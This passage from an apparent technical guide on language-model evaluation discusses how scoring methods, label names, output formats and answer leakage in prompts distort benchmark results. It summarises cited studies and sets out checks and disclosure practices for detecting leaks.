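With minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the label words probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. The label-probability method still picks the more probable label. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can carry information, so Pecher and colleagues go too far when they describe such decisions as more or less random. Suppose "positive" gets 10⁻⁸ after a glowing review and "negative" gets 10⁻¹⁰. If the ratio reverses after a hostile review, the method works. It fails if "positive" stays 100 times likelier whatever the review, because every review is then labeled positive.

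Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities were generally also more accurate. The correlation was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B. However, Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews well even with very low label probabilities.

Calibration removes a model's constant preference for one label. The tester runs the prompt with an empty review, measures how much probability the model gives each label, and adjusts the real results to correct for any imbalance. Compared with using worked examples, the results for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 1.5 points better on film reviews to 8 points worse on news.

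Scoring the written reply avoids tiny probabilities but misses correct judgements that don't use a label, such as "a delight from start to finish" after "All in all, the film was". A model can therefore score below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, because every reply without a label is marked wrong.

The two methods can disagree even when the prompt is clear. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity tests with ten models. On the multiple-choice questions of RedSage-Bench, the choice of method decided which of two models looked better:

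| Model | Written reply | Label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the probabilities at the start of its reply probably don't reflect its final choice. Gemma 4 probably lost points because the program that searches for the answer didn't recognise the form of its replies. Berriche's team don't consider either scoring method better in general. If people will read a model's written replies, it is more relevant to score those replies, provided the tester can extract the answers reliably.

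Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that scoring methods cause much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tried twelve wordings of the same instructions on seven models. When they scored answers by label probabilities, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on the harder ARC science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model read the written replies and compared them with the correct answers, Gemma's accuracy stayed around 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Pecher's team also used label probabilities to score minimal multiple-choice prompts, so the spread they found might have been smaller with written replies and a capable grader.

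The average score can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua's team had people check replies to 50 questions per dataset under all twelve wordings. The verdict was the same across all wordings for 86% of the ARC questions, but for only 52% of the graduate-level GPQA Diamond questions. Wording evidently still affected results on difficult questions, even though the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

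### Replacing label names with symbols

If a tester worries that the label names help a model, they can replace the names with symbols, such as A for SAFE and B for VULNERABLE. This tests whether the model can apply a rule without relying on what the names suggest. It also stops the model from matching a word in the case text to the same word in a label. But if the prompt doesn't explain the symbols, the model has to infer their meaning from worked examples, and without examples it can only guess.

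In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) measured this loss in detecting online posts and search results that advertise illegal goods and services. They gave Mistral 7B worked examples with ordinary labels ("benign" and "illicit"), swapped labels, or symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 examples, the ordinary labels worked best. From 32 examples on, the symbols and even the swapped labels did about as well or slightly better, so the model had learned the rule from the examples.

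Symbols hurt performance much more when the model had to choose among 13 classes, such as "gambling", "weapon" and "benign". The model did much better with the ordinary names, however many examples the prompt contained. One reason may be that many classes need many examples. If a tester draws 32 examples at random from 13 equally common classes, on average one class won't appear, and the model has no way to learn its symbol.

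Deleting the labels from the worked examples because they are answers would be a worse mistake. Those labels are part of the task specification, as long as the examples aren't test items. With 32 unlabelled examples, Mistral did worse than with no examples, and its false positive rate was 42%, compared with 8% when the examples had labels.

Earlier experiments also found that label names matter. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. After training on 32 examples, the small model ALBERT was 22 points more accurate when "yes" meant that it follows than when "no" did. Unrelated words such as "cat" and "dog" also made learning much slower. The instruction mattered surprisingly little. With "yes" and "no" as answers, models often did just as well when an irrelevant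 sentence replaced the instruction, and an instruction-tuned model called T0++ scored 78% both with a proper question and with "Is that grammatically correct?" But removing all the text around the two sentences hurt performance badly.

*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) replaced class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Every model did worse, but they could still sort requests to a digital assistant into 64 types. Their accuracy at recognising emotions fell much further. The requests may have been easier because each prompt contained the worked examples most similar to the item. Copying the label of the most similar example gave 75% accuracy on the requests but a score of 11 out of 100 on the emotions. A model can therefore do well with symbols as labels by copying the label of a similar example, without understanding what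 the items in each class have in common.

Explaining the symbols in the prompt solves the guessing problem, but other problems can remain. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, asked models to check claims against evidence and reply with either a label or a letter that stood for it. They compared pairs of replies to the same claim with different evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.0% of pairs contained at least one invalid reply when it used letters, compared with 8.2% when it used the label words. Many of the invalid replies reached the 16-token limit, so the model was probably writing more than the single letter.

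### Correct answers in the wrong form

A loose output format can make a model look less able. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions under four prompts. They extracted the answers both with a program that searches for fixed patterns, such as "The answer is", and with xFinder, a language model trained for this purpose. The table shows average accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU.

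| Prompt | Pattern search | xFinder | Replies in which the search found no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Reason first, then answer | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Fixed answer format | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Five worked examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

Reasoning first scores 2.3 points higher than a fixed format when xFinder extracts the answers, but no higher when a pattern search does. On science and mathematics questions, the gain is 3.6 points with xFinder and 1.3 with the pattern search. A strict format makes scoring easy but discourages the reasoning that helps on such questions. A reasonable compromise is to ask the model to reason first and then give its answer on a final line in a fixed form.

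xFinder isn't neutral either, because it sometimes answers the question itself. When Molfese's team gave it replies that favoured no option, the larger version still named one in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording. The option it named was the correct one 68% to 75% of the time, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. Errors of this kind raise scores, so some of the apparent gain from free reasoning may come from the extractor.

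Format errors also distort comparisons between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that pattern searches found no answer in 47% of Llama 3 3B's replies on MMLU-Pro, but in only 6% of the 70B model's. The gap in their scores would therefore exaggerate the gap in their knowledge. Strong models also lose points to format errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics puzzles, simple repairs such as removing item numbers from the replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

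Even a neutral format line can lead models to give invalid replies. One test in the cybersecurity audit showed the reply format with a placeholder where the answer should go. Gemma 4 copied the placeholder, and three other models returned mostly empty replies or continued the instruction. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder. Another test didn't make clear enough that some questions have several correct answers. Eight models gave only one answer to between 10% and 33% of those questions and got no credit for them.

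How the tester counts unreadable replies can matter even more. In a task on the causes of software vulnerabilities, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, so the official score, which ignored unreadable replies, was 100%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong would give 0.2%. With a clearer prompt and a better answer extractor, the model scored 70.9%. A tester should count unreadable replies as errors in the main score, report their number, and look at some of them before drawing conclusions about the model.

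### Did the rewrite remove a leak or the task?

When accuracy falls after a rewrite, the easiest check is to score the saved replies again with a more tolerant extractor, which Berriche and colleagues call re-scoring. The replies stay the same, so any change in the result must come from the scoring. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a case where scoring explained the entire effect. Without a hint, 154 of 400 replies counted as correct, and with a misleading hint, none did. But every reply marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the scoring program treated as part of the answer. With the markers removed, all 800 replies counted as correct.

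If accuracy is still lower after re-scoring, the tester can use items that never contained a leak as a comparison. Suppose 60 of 200 bug reports name the faulty file. A model finds the file for 96% of these and for 60% of the other 140, or 70.8% overall. The tester deletes the file names but also shortens the instruction, and accuracy falls to 45% on both groups. The 140 clean reports haven't changed, so the 15-point fall on them must come from the shorter instruction. Accuracy on the leaky reports fell by 51 points, and the extra 36 are due to removing the leak, assuming the shorter instruction hurt both groups equally. Of the overall fall of 25.8 points, removing the leak therefore accounts for 10.8 and the shorter instruction for 15.

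This comparison works only if the deletions removed nothing but the answer. As with the medical cases, masking can also remove legitimate evidence, and a drop in scores on the leaky items would then reflect the loss of both the answer and that evidence.

If the leak is in the instruction, every item has it and no clean group exists. The tester then needs four versions of the prompt, with and without the answer, and with and without the full task specification. The results might look like this:

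| | Full specification | Label set and definitions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | 88% | 80% |
| Answer removed | 70% | 52% |

A rewrite that removed both would lower the score from 88% to 52%. Removing the answer accounts for 18 of these 36 points if it is done first and 28 if it is done second. The order matters because the answer also tells the model what kind of reply to give, so a missing label set does less harm while the answer is there. Chen and Li found a similar dependence on order when they separated the effects of better evidence and better answers in fact-checking. Better evidence accounted for 7.92 points of a 9.61-point gain when they changed it first and 9.08 when they changed it second. For a prompt rewrite, the fall from 88% to 70% is the useful figure, because the tester should be using the prompt with the full specification and no answer.

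A tester who lacks the resources for four versions can look for signs that the prompt no longer makes the task clear. If it doesn't, more replies will lack a valid label, the label words will become less probable, and small changes in wording will shift the score more. Adding a few worked examples with balanced labels should then restore much of the accuracy. Recovery alone isn't proof, because examples can also teach a model how to solve the items, so the tester should add the same examples to a fully specified prompt and check whether they help less.

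## How can a tester check a prompt for leaks?

A tester can check a finished prompt in several ways, and each misses something another would catch. The table lists the checks from least work to most. Only the last two always need new runs of the model under test.

| Check | What the tester does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| String search | Searches each prompt for the target label and its synonyms | Answers stated outright | Hints, telling details and slanted instructions |
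| Blind reading | Asks someone without the answer key which answer the wording suggests | Presuppositions and paraphrased answers | Patterns that show only across many items |
| Partial-input probe | Has a classifier or model predict the answers from part of the prompt | Patterns that no reader would notice | Leaks that work only together with the rest of the prompt |
| Matched wordings | Runs the same items under neutral and presupposing instructions | The pull of the instruction | Leaks in the case text, which all versions share |
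| Label swap | Makes the suspect text point to the opposite answer | Whether the model follows that text | Leaks that nobody suspected |

### Searching for the answer

The search should cover the full text the model receives, because the software that runs a test often adds material to the tester's template. Yang and colleagues audited nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and confirmed that four had, in some version, included test tasks, answers or hidden test information in the prompts, the examples or the surrounding software.

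A leak of this kind can also hide a real difference. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, had AI agents send recipe requests to a program that enforced rules the models couldn't know, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes. After rejecting a request, one version explained the problem in plain English, and another also gave the exact change to make. In an early experiment, the two versions did about equally well. Canedo traced this to answers in text the model could see, including the error messages, and wrote a script to search for them. With the answers removed, agents running on two Claude models had task completion rates 37 to 40 percentage points higher when they received the exact change than with the explanation alone.

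Some search hits are not leaks. The word "vulnerable" appears in every prompt of a security test as part of the label set, so the tester should search the case text separately and compare the hits by label. The word hardly helps a model if it occurs in 30 of 100 flawed files and 28 of 100 sound ones, but it does help if it occurs in 30 flawed files and only 2 sound ones. Short strings also match by accident. When Yang and colleagues searched bug reports for lines of the fix, they counted only lines with at least five code tokens and 20 non-space characters.

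A tester can measure accidental matches by repeating the search with answers from other items. If the wrong answers match nearly as often as the right ones, the matches are weak evidence of a leak. Yang and colleagues used a similar control on a different program, which checked whether a model had reproduced a known fix.

A word search misses leaks that contain no telltale word. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) deals with models that predict when a patient will leave hospital. Earlier studies deleted explicit discharge terms from the daily notes, but signs of discharge planning can remain because doctors and nurses start planning before the patient leaves. When the search finds an answer, deleting it is safer than replacing it with a placeholder, because placeholders became a clue in the hospital summaries that Zhu and colleagues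 tested.

### Reading without the answer key

A tester can remove the evidence that the model is supposed to judge and give the rest of the prompt to a reader who doesn't know the answer. For the greeting function, the reader would see the instruction, the function name and the comments, but not the code. The reader guesses the verdict and marks the phrase that led to the guess, and the tester then compares the guesses with the answer key. Someone who already knows the answer is a poor judge because they can easily read it into harmless wording.

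Language models can do some of this reading, with or without the key. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a model to check hints for mathematics problems. The model is given the correct answer and one hint, and must reply "yes" if the hint states that answer or an equivalent value. This catches "0.5" when the key has "1/2", which a simple string search would miss. But the model must reply "no" if the hint only describes a method or part of the set-up, even if a single trivial step remains.

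*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether language models can work out which variables cause which. A peer reviewer worried that the prompts gave the answers away. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 give the complete prompts two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how easily a reader could recognise the benchmark and one for how much of the causal structure a reader could infer. It rated prompts with the disguised variable names used in the experiments and prompts with the original names. Including the original names helps test the auditor, because one that also gave those prompts low ratings would probably be missing leaks.

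### Predicting the answer from options and a hint

A tester can use a partial-input probe to measure a leak rather than rely on a reader's guess. The tester trains one classifier to predict the target label with the suspect text and another to predict it without that text. The difference in how well they predict the label estimates how much the text adds, as conditional V-information does.

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, used such probes on hints for models that answer questions about images. A small model takes the image and the question and writes a hint about what to examine, and a larger model then answers the multiple-choice question with the hint in its prompt. On A-OKVQA, a test of everyday knowledge about photographs, the hints raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 82.9% to 90.6%.

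There was good reason to suspect a leak, because GPT-5 had seen the correct answers when it wrote the hints used to train the small model. It was told not to reveal them, but such instructions don't always work. When Hou and colleagues gave a similar instruction to an untrained version of the hint writer, 72 of its 1,145 hints clearly favoured one option, though not always the correct one.

One set of probes was trained on the four answer options alone, and another on the options plus the hint. No probe received the image or the question. The simplest probe put a linear classifier on top of a fixed model that turns text into numbers. A second replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, and a third also adjusted the text model during training. Random guessing among the four options would give an expected accuracy of 25%.

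| Probe | Options only | With hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku | With hints for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | With hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 24.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Small neural network | 25.7% | 23.6% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Text model also trained | 27.4% | 28.6% | 23.9% | 30.5% |

None of the hints improved the probes' predictions significantly, but the probes are weak. To use a hint that names the right option, a probe must identify which of the four positions that option occupies, and a linear classifier on a single summary of the text may be unable to do so. The 95% intervals for the strongest probe also reach 37 to 38% for two of the three sets of hints, so the probes could have missed a leak of several points.

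A stronger test gave the large models the question and the options without the image, first without the hint and then with it. With the hint, Gemini's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.5% on A-OKVQA and from 40.1% to 46.4% on Visual7W, another test about photographs. The hints therefore carry a mild cue that works without the image, which the trained probes did not detect.

Hou and colleagues conclude that this cue doesn't explain most of the benefit, because accuracy without the image stays far below accuracy with it. The gains are a better comparison than the totals, and 4.5 points without the image looks large beside 7.7 points with it. But a model without the image gets many more questions wrong, so a cue has more errors to correct. By the formula for leaked cues, a + q·f·(1 − a), the share of errors corrected without the image is

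q·f = 4.5 ÷ 51.0 ≈ 0.089

With the image, Gemini got only 17.1% of the questions wrong, so the same cue would add about 0.089 × 17.1, or 1.5 points. That supports their conclusion, provided the cue is equally useful on questions that stay difficult with the image.

A tester can also use questions that the hint writer answered wrongly. If the hints reveal the writer's answer, the larger model should choose that wrong option more often with the hint than without it. On A-OKVQA, Gemini chose it 20% of the time with the hint and 24% without.

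### Six features of the answer text

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a probe that doesn't need a language model. They applied it to tests that contain correct and incorrect statements, and computed six features of each text:

- the number of negations, such as "no" or "nothing"
- whether the text begins with a negation
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
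- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of words, measured as distinct words divided by all words

A logistic classifier then used a weighted sum of the features to predict which texts were correct. The main measure is AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Test | AUC | Accuracy |
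|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (invented answers) | 0.973 | 94.4% |
| MedHallu (invented medical answers) | 0.821 | 74.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.715 | 68.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0.542 | 75.0% |
| PIQA (practical physics) | 0.509 | 50.2% |

In HaluEval QA, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so length alone nearly reveals the label. Without the features for length and word variety, the classifier's AUC falls to 0.544. The problem also affects HaluBench, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA. The 75% accuracy on OpenBookQA doesn't indicate a leak, because three quarters of its options are wrong and always answering "wrong" would score the same.

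In TruthfulQA, the main clue to the correct answer is negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Namjoo and colleagues treat this as a leak but concede that a denial is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception.

Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs of answers that contribute most to the pattern:

1. Train the classifier on all pairs and note the weight β of each feature.
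2. For each pair, measure how much the correct and the incorrect answer differ in each feature, as a multiple Δz of that feature's standard deviation.
3. Add up |β| · |Δz| over the features in which the pair differs in the same direction as the test as a whole.
4. Remove the pair with the highest sum, retrain the classifier, and repeat until AUC is at or below a chosen limit.
5. Go through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push AUC above the limit.

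With a limit of 0.53, this cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Step 5 restored 89 pairs. The ranking of 14 models differed somewhat between the full and reduced tests, with a rank correlation of 0.915, but 8% of random selections of the same size changed the ranking more.

The removal also changed the mix of topics. Only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition were left, compared with 12 of 13 about advertising. The low final AUC was calculated from the same six features that guided the removal, so other clues may remain.

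Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) did an early version of this audit in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They trained logistic classifiers mainly on counts of single words and word pairs in the prompts of 19 tests. On nine of the tests, the classifiers predicted the correct answers noticeably better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance) above 0.2.

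Even if a classifier can predict the answer from a clue, language models may not use that clue. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared the models' accuracy on items the classifier had got right with their accuracy on items it had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the items the classifier had got right, but the evidence was only moderate, and those items may simply have been easier.

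### How research on explanations handled leaks

Researchers who study written explanations met the same problem from the other side. They wanted to know whether a model's explanation helps an observer to predict the model's answer. An explanation that just repeats the answer makes prediction easy but explains nothing. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with this by sorting the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it without the question. Within each group, they measured how much the explanation helps an observer who also has the question:

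gain = (share predicted correctly from question and explanation) − (share predicted correctly from the question alone)

The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak.

| Group | Explanations | Correct from the question alone | Correct with the explanation added | Gain |
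|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 62 | 78 | 20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 87 | 15 points |

The overall gain is 15 points, but LAS is (20 − 5) ÷ 2, or 7.5. The explanations help only where they give the answer away. A tester can group prompts the same way, by whether a probe finds the answer in the suspect text, and report accuracy for each group.

LAS becomes unstable when nearly every explanation leaks. In one of the two datasets that Hase and colleagues used, about 97% of the human-written explanations leaked, so the remaining 3% counted for half of the score. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined.

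The researchers used T5, a fairly small language model, as the observer, but they also did its task themselves for 600 items. They recovered the answer from the explanation alone in 428 cases, including 87 that T5 missed. T5 succeeded in 45 cases where they failed. Both the researchers and T5 must have guessed some answers correctly by luck, since each item had only three possible answers.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to remove the influence of the leak instead of sorting by it. Their method has four steps:

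1. Train a deliberately simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and identify the words it relies on. A simple model can't learn the reasoning, so these words are probably giveaways.
2. Have a language model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, which produces several versions of every explanation.
3. Train the observer on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.
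4. Measure how much the original explanation raises the log-probability of the correct label compared with the question alone.

They tested this on yes/no questions that call for several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

| Explanation | RORA score | Score without steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts and a sentence stating the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
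| Only the sentence stating the answer | 0.038 | 0.673 |

With RORA, the added sentence makes almost no difference, but this result depends on the settings. With a very strong penalty, the observer also ignored useful content, and all the scores fell towards zero.

Step 1 is useful even without the others. A tester can run the string search on the words that a simple classifier relies on, which may include some that nobody would have thought of, such as the symptoms and abbreviations in Zhu and colleagues' hospital summaries.

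### Changing the wording and swapping the labels

Searches and probes show that an answer is available in the prompt. To find out whether the tested model uses it, the tester has to run the model on changed prompts. To check an instruction, the tester runs the same items with a neutral version of it and with versions that presuppose each possible answer in turn.

A tester needs the neutral version to see how much each slanted version changes the result, because comparing the slanted versions with each other shows only the gap between them. In the code security test by Shahriar and colleagues, average recall was 19.6 points higher when the prompt asked for violations of coding guidelines than when it asked the model to verify compliance. Most of this gap came from the request for violations, since asking for compliance lowered recall by only 3.5 points compared with the neutral prompt. In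 the comparison between the sentence about recognising safe code and the one warning about missed flaws, the warning barely changed recall, so nearly all of the gap came from the sentence about safe code.

The tester should also run the same prompt twice, because many models don't give the same answers every time. When Hou and colleagues repeated their test without hints, GPT-5 Nano correctly answered 15.6% of the questions it had got wrong before and missed 2.2% of those it had got right. Its overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Without the repeat run, a tester who had changed the prompt's wording could easily have credited the new wording with those corrections.

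A tester can swap labels to check whether a model relies on a clue that varies between items. If the flawed functions have names ending in `_bad` and the sound ones have names ending in `_good`, the tester swaps the endings without changing the code. Suppose accuracy is 85% with the original names and 35% with the swapped ones. If the model is equally likely to follow a name whether or not it could judge the code, the 50-point difference means it follows the name on 50% of items. Its accuracy without the clue would then be 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 70%.

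A third run with random names checks this estimate. If accuracy is 60%, the names added 25 points instead of 15, because the model relied on them more when it was unsure. If the model ignores the names, all three scores will be about the same.

Swapping text between items at random is easier than reversing it, but the result is harder to interpret. When Hou and colleagues gave models hints written for other images, Gemini's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell to 81.4%, slightly below its score without any hint, so the content of the hints matters. But a hint that points to the right part of the picture and a hint that names the answer would both stop helping when paired with the wrong image, so a tester can't use this method to tell a useful hint from a leak.

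### When the check itself is wrong

A weak probe can miss an obvious leak. The tester can check the probe by writing the correct answer into some of the prompts, worded as a real leak might be, and running the probe again. If it misses the planted answers, its failure to find other leaks isn't evidence that the prompts have none.

A strong probe can wrongly suggest a leak because it can do the task legitimately. Namjoo and colleagues cite a study in which a language model, trained to choose between the answers in TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, reached 83%, compared with 69% from six text features. But anyone who knows that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the body can recognise that statement as true without the question. Some of the model's advantage may come from such knowledge, which is what the test is meant to measure. Simple text features can't encode such facts, so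 their results are easier to interpret, although they miss more leaks.

Testing with partial inputs can also miss clues that help only in combination with the rest of the prompt, however strong the probe is. For example, a weakness type can indicate which flaw to look for in the code, but a probe that receives the type without the code will not detect that leak.

The number of items limits what any check can detect. Hou and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen hints and found none that revealed the answer, but as many as 3% of all the hints could still do so, or about 34 of the 1,145 in the test. If a probe has two equally common labels, a tester needs about 780 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing.

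In a large test, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. PIQA's AUC of 0.509 is significantly above chance with 3,676 texts, but an advantage that small hardly matters. RTE has only 277 texts, and although its AUC was 0.500, the 95% interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so a moderate leak remains possible. The size of the effect and its interval are therefore more informative than whether the result is significant.

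### What to disclose

When a check finds nothing, the tester should report which check was used and not claim that the prompts are free of leaks. Yang and colleagues applied a strict version of this rule to nine set-ups. In each, they examined three routes by which answers could reach a model, and called a route closed only if they had complete evidence that it was. They counted missing evidence as "unknown". None of the 27 routes qualified as closed.

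A reader needs the following to judge a rewritten test:

- the full prompts before and after the rewrite, exactly as the model received them, including standing instructions, worked examples and any text that software inserted
- both scores on the same items, with recall and the false positive rate where there are two labels, the number of unreadable replies, and the variation between identical runs
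- the result of every probe, with the text it received, its score without the suspect text, the interval around the difference, and whether it found a planted leak
- the number of items that the tester masked, rebuilt or dropped, broken down by label and topic, with a list of the items so that others can restore them
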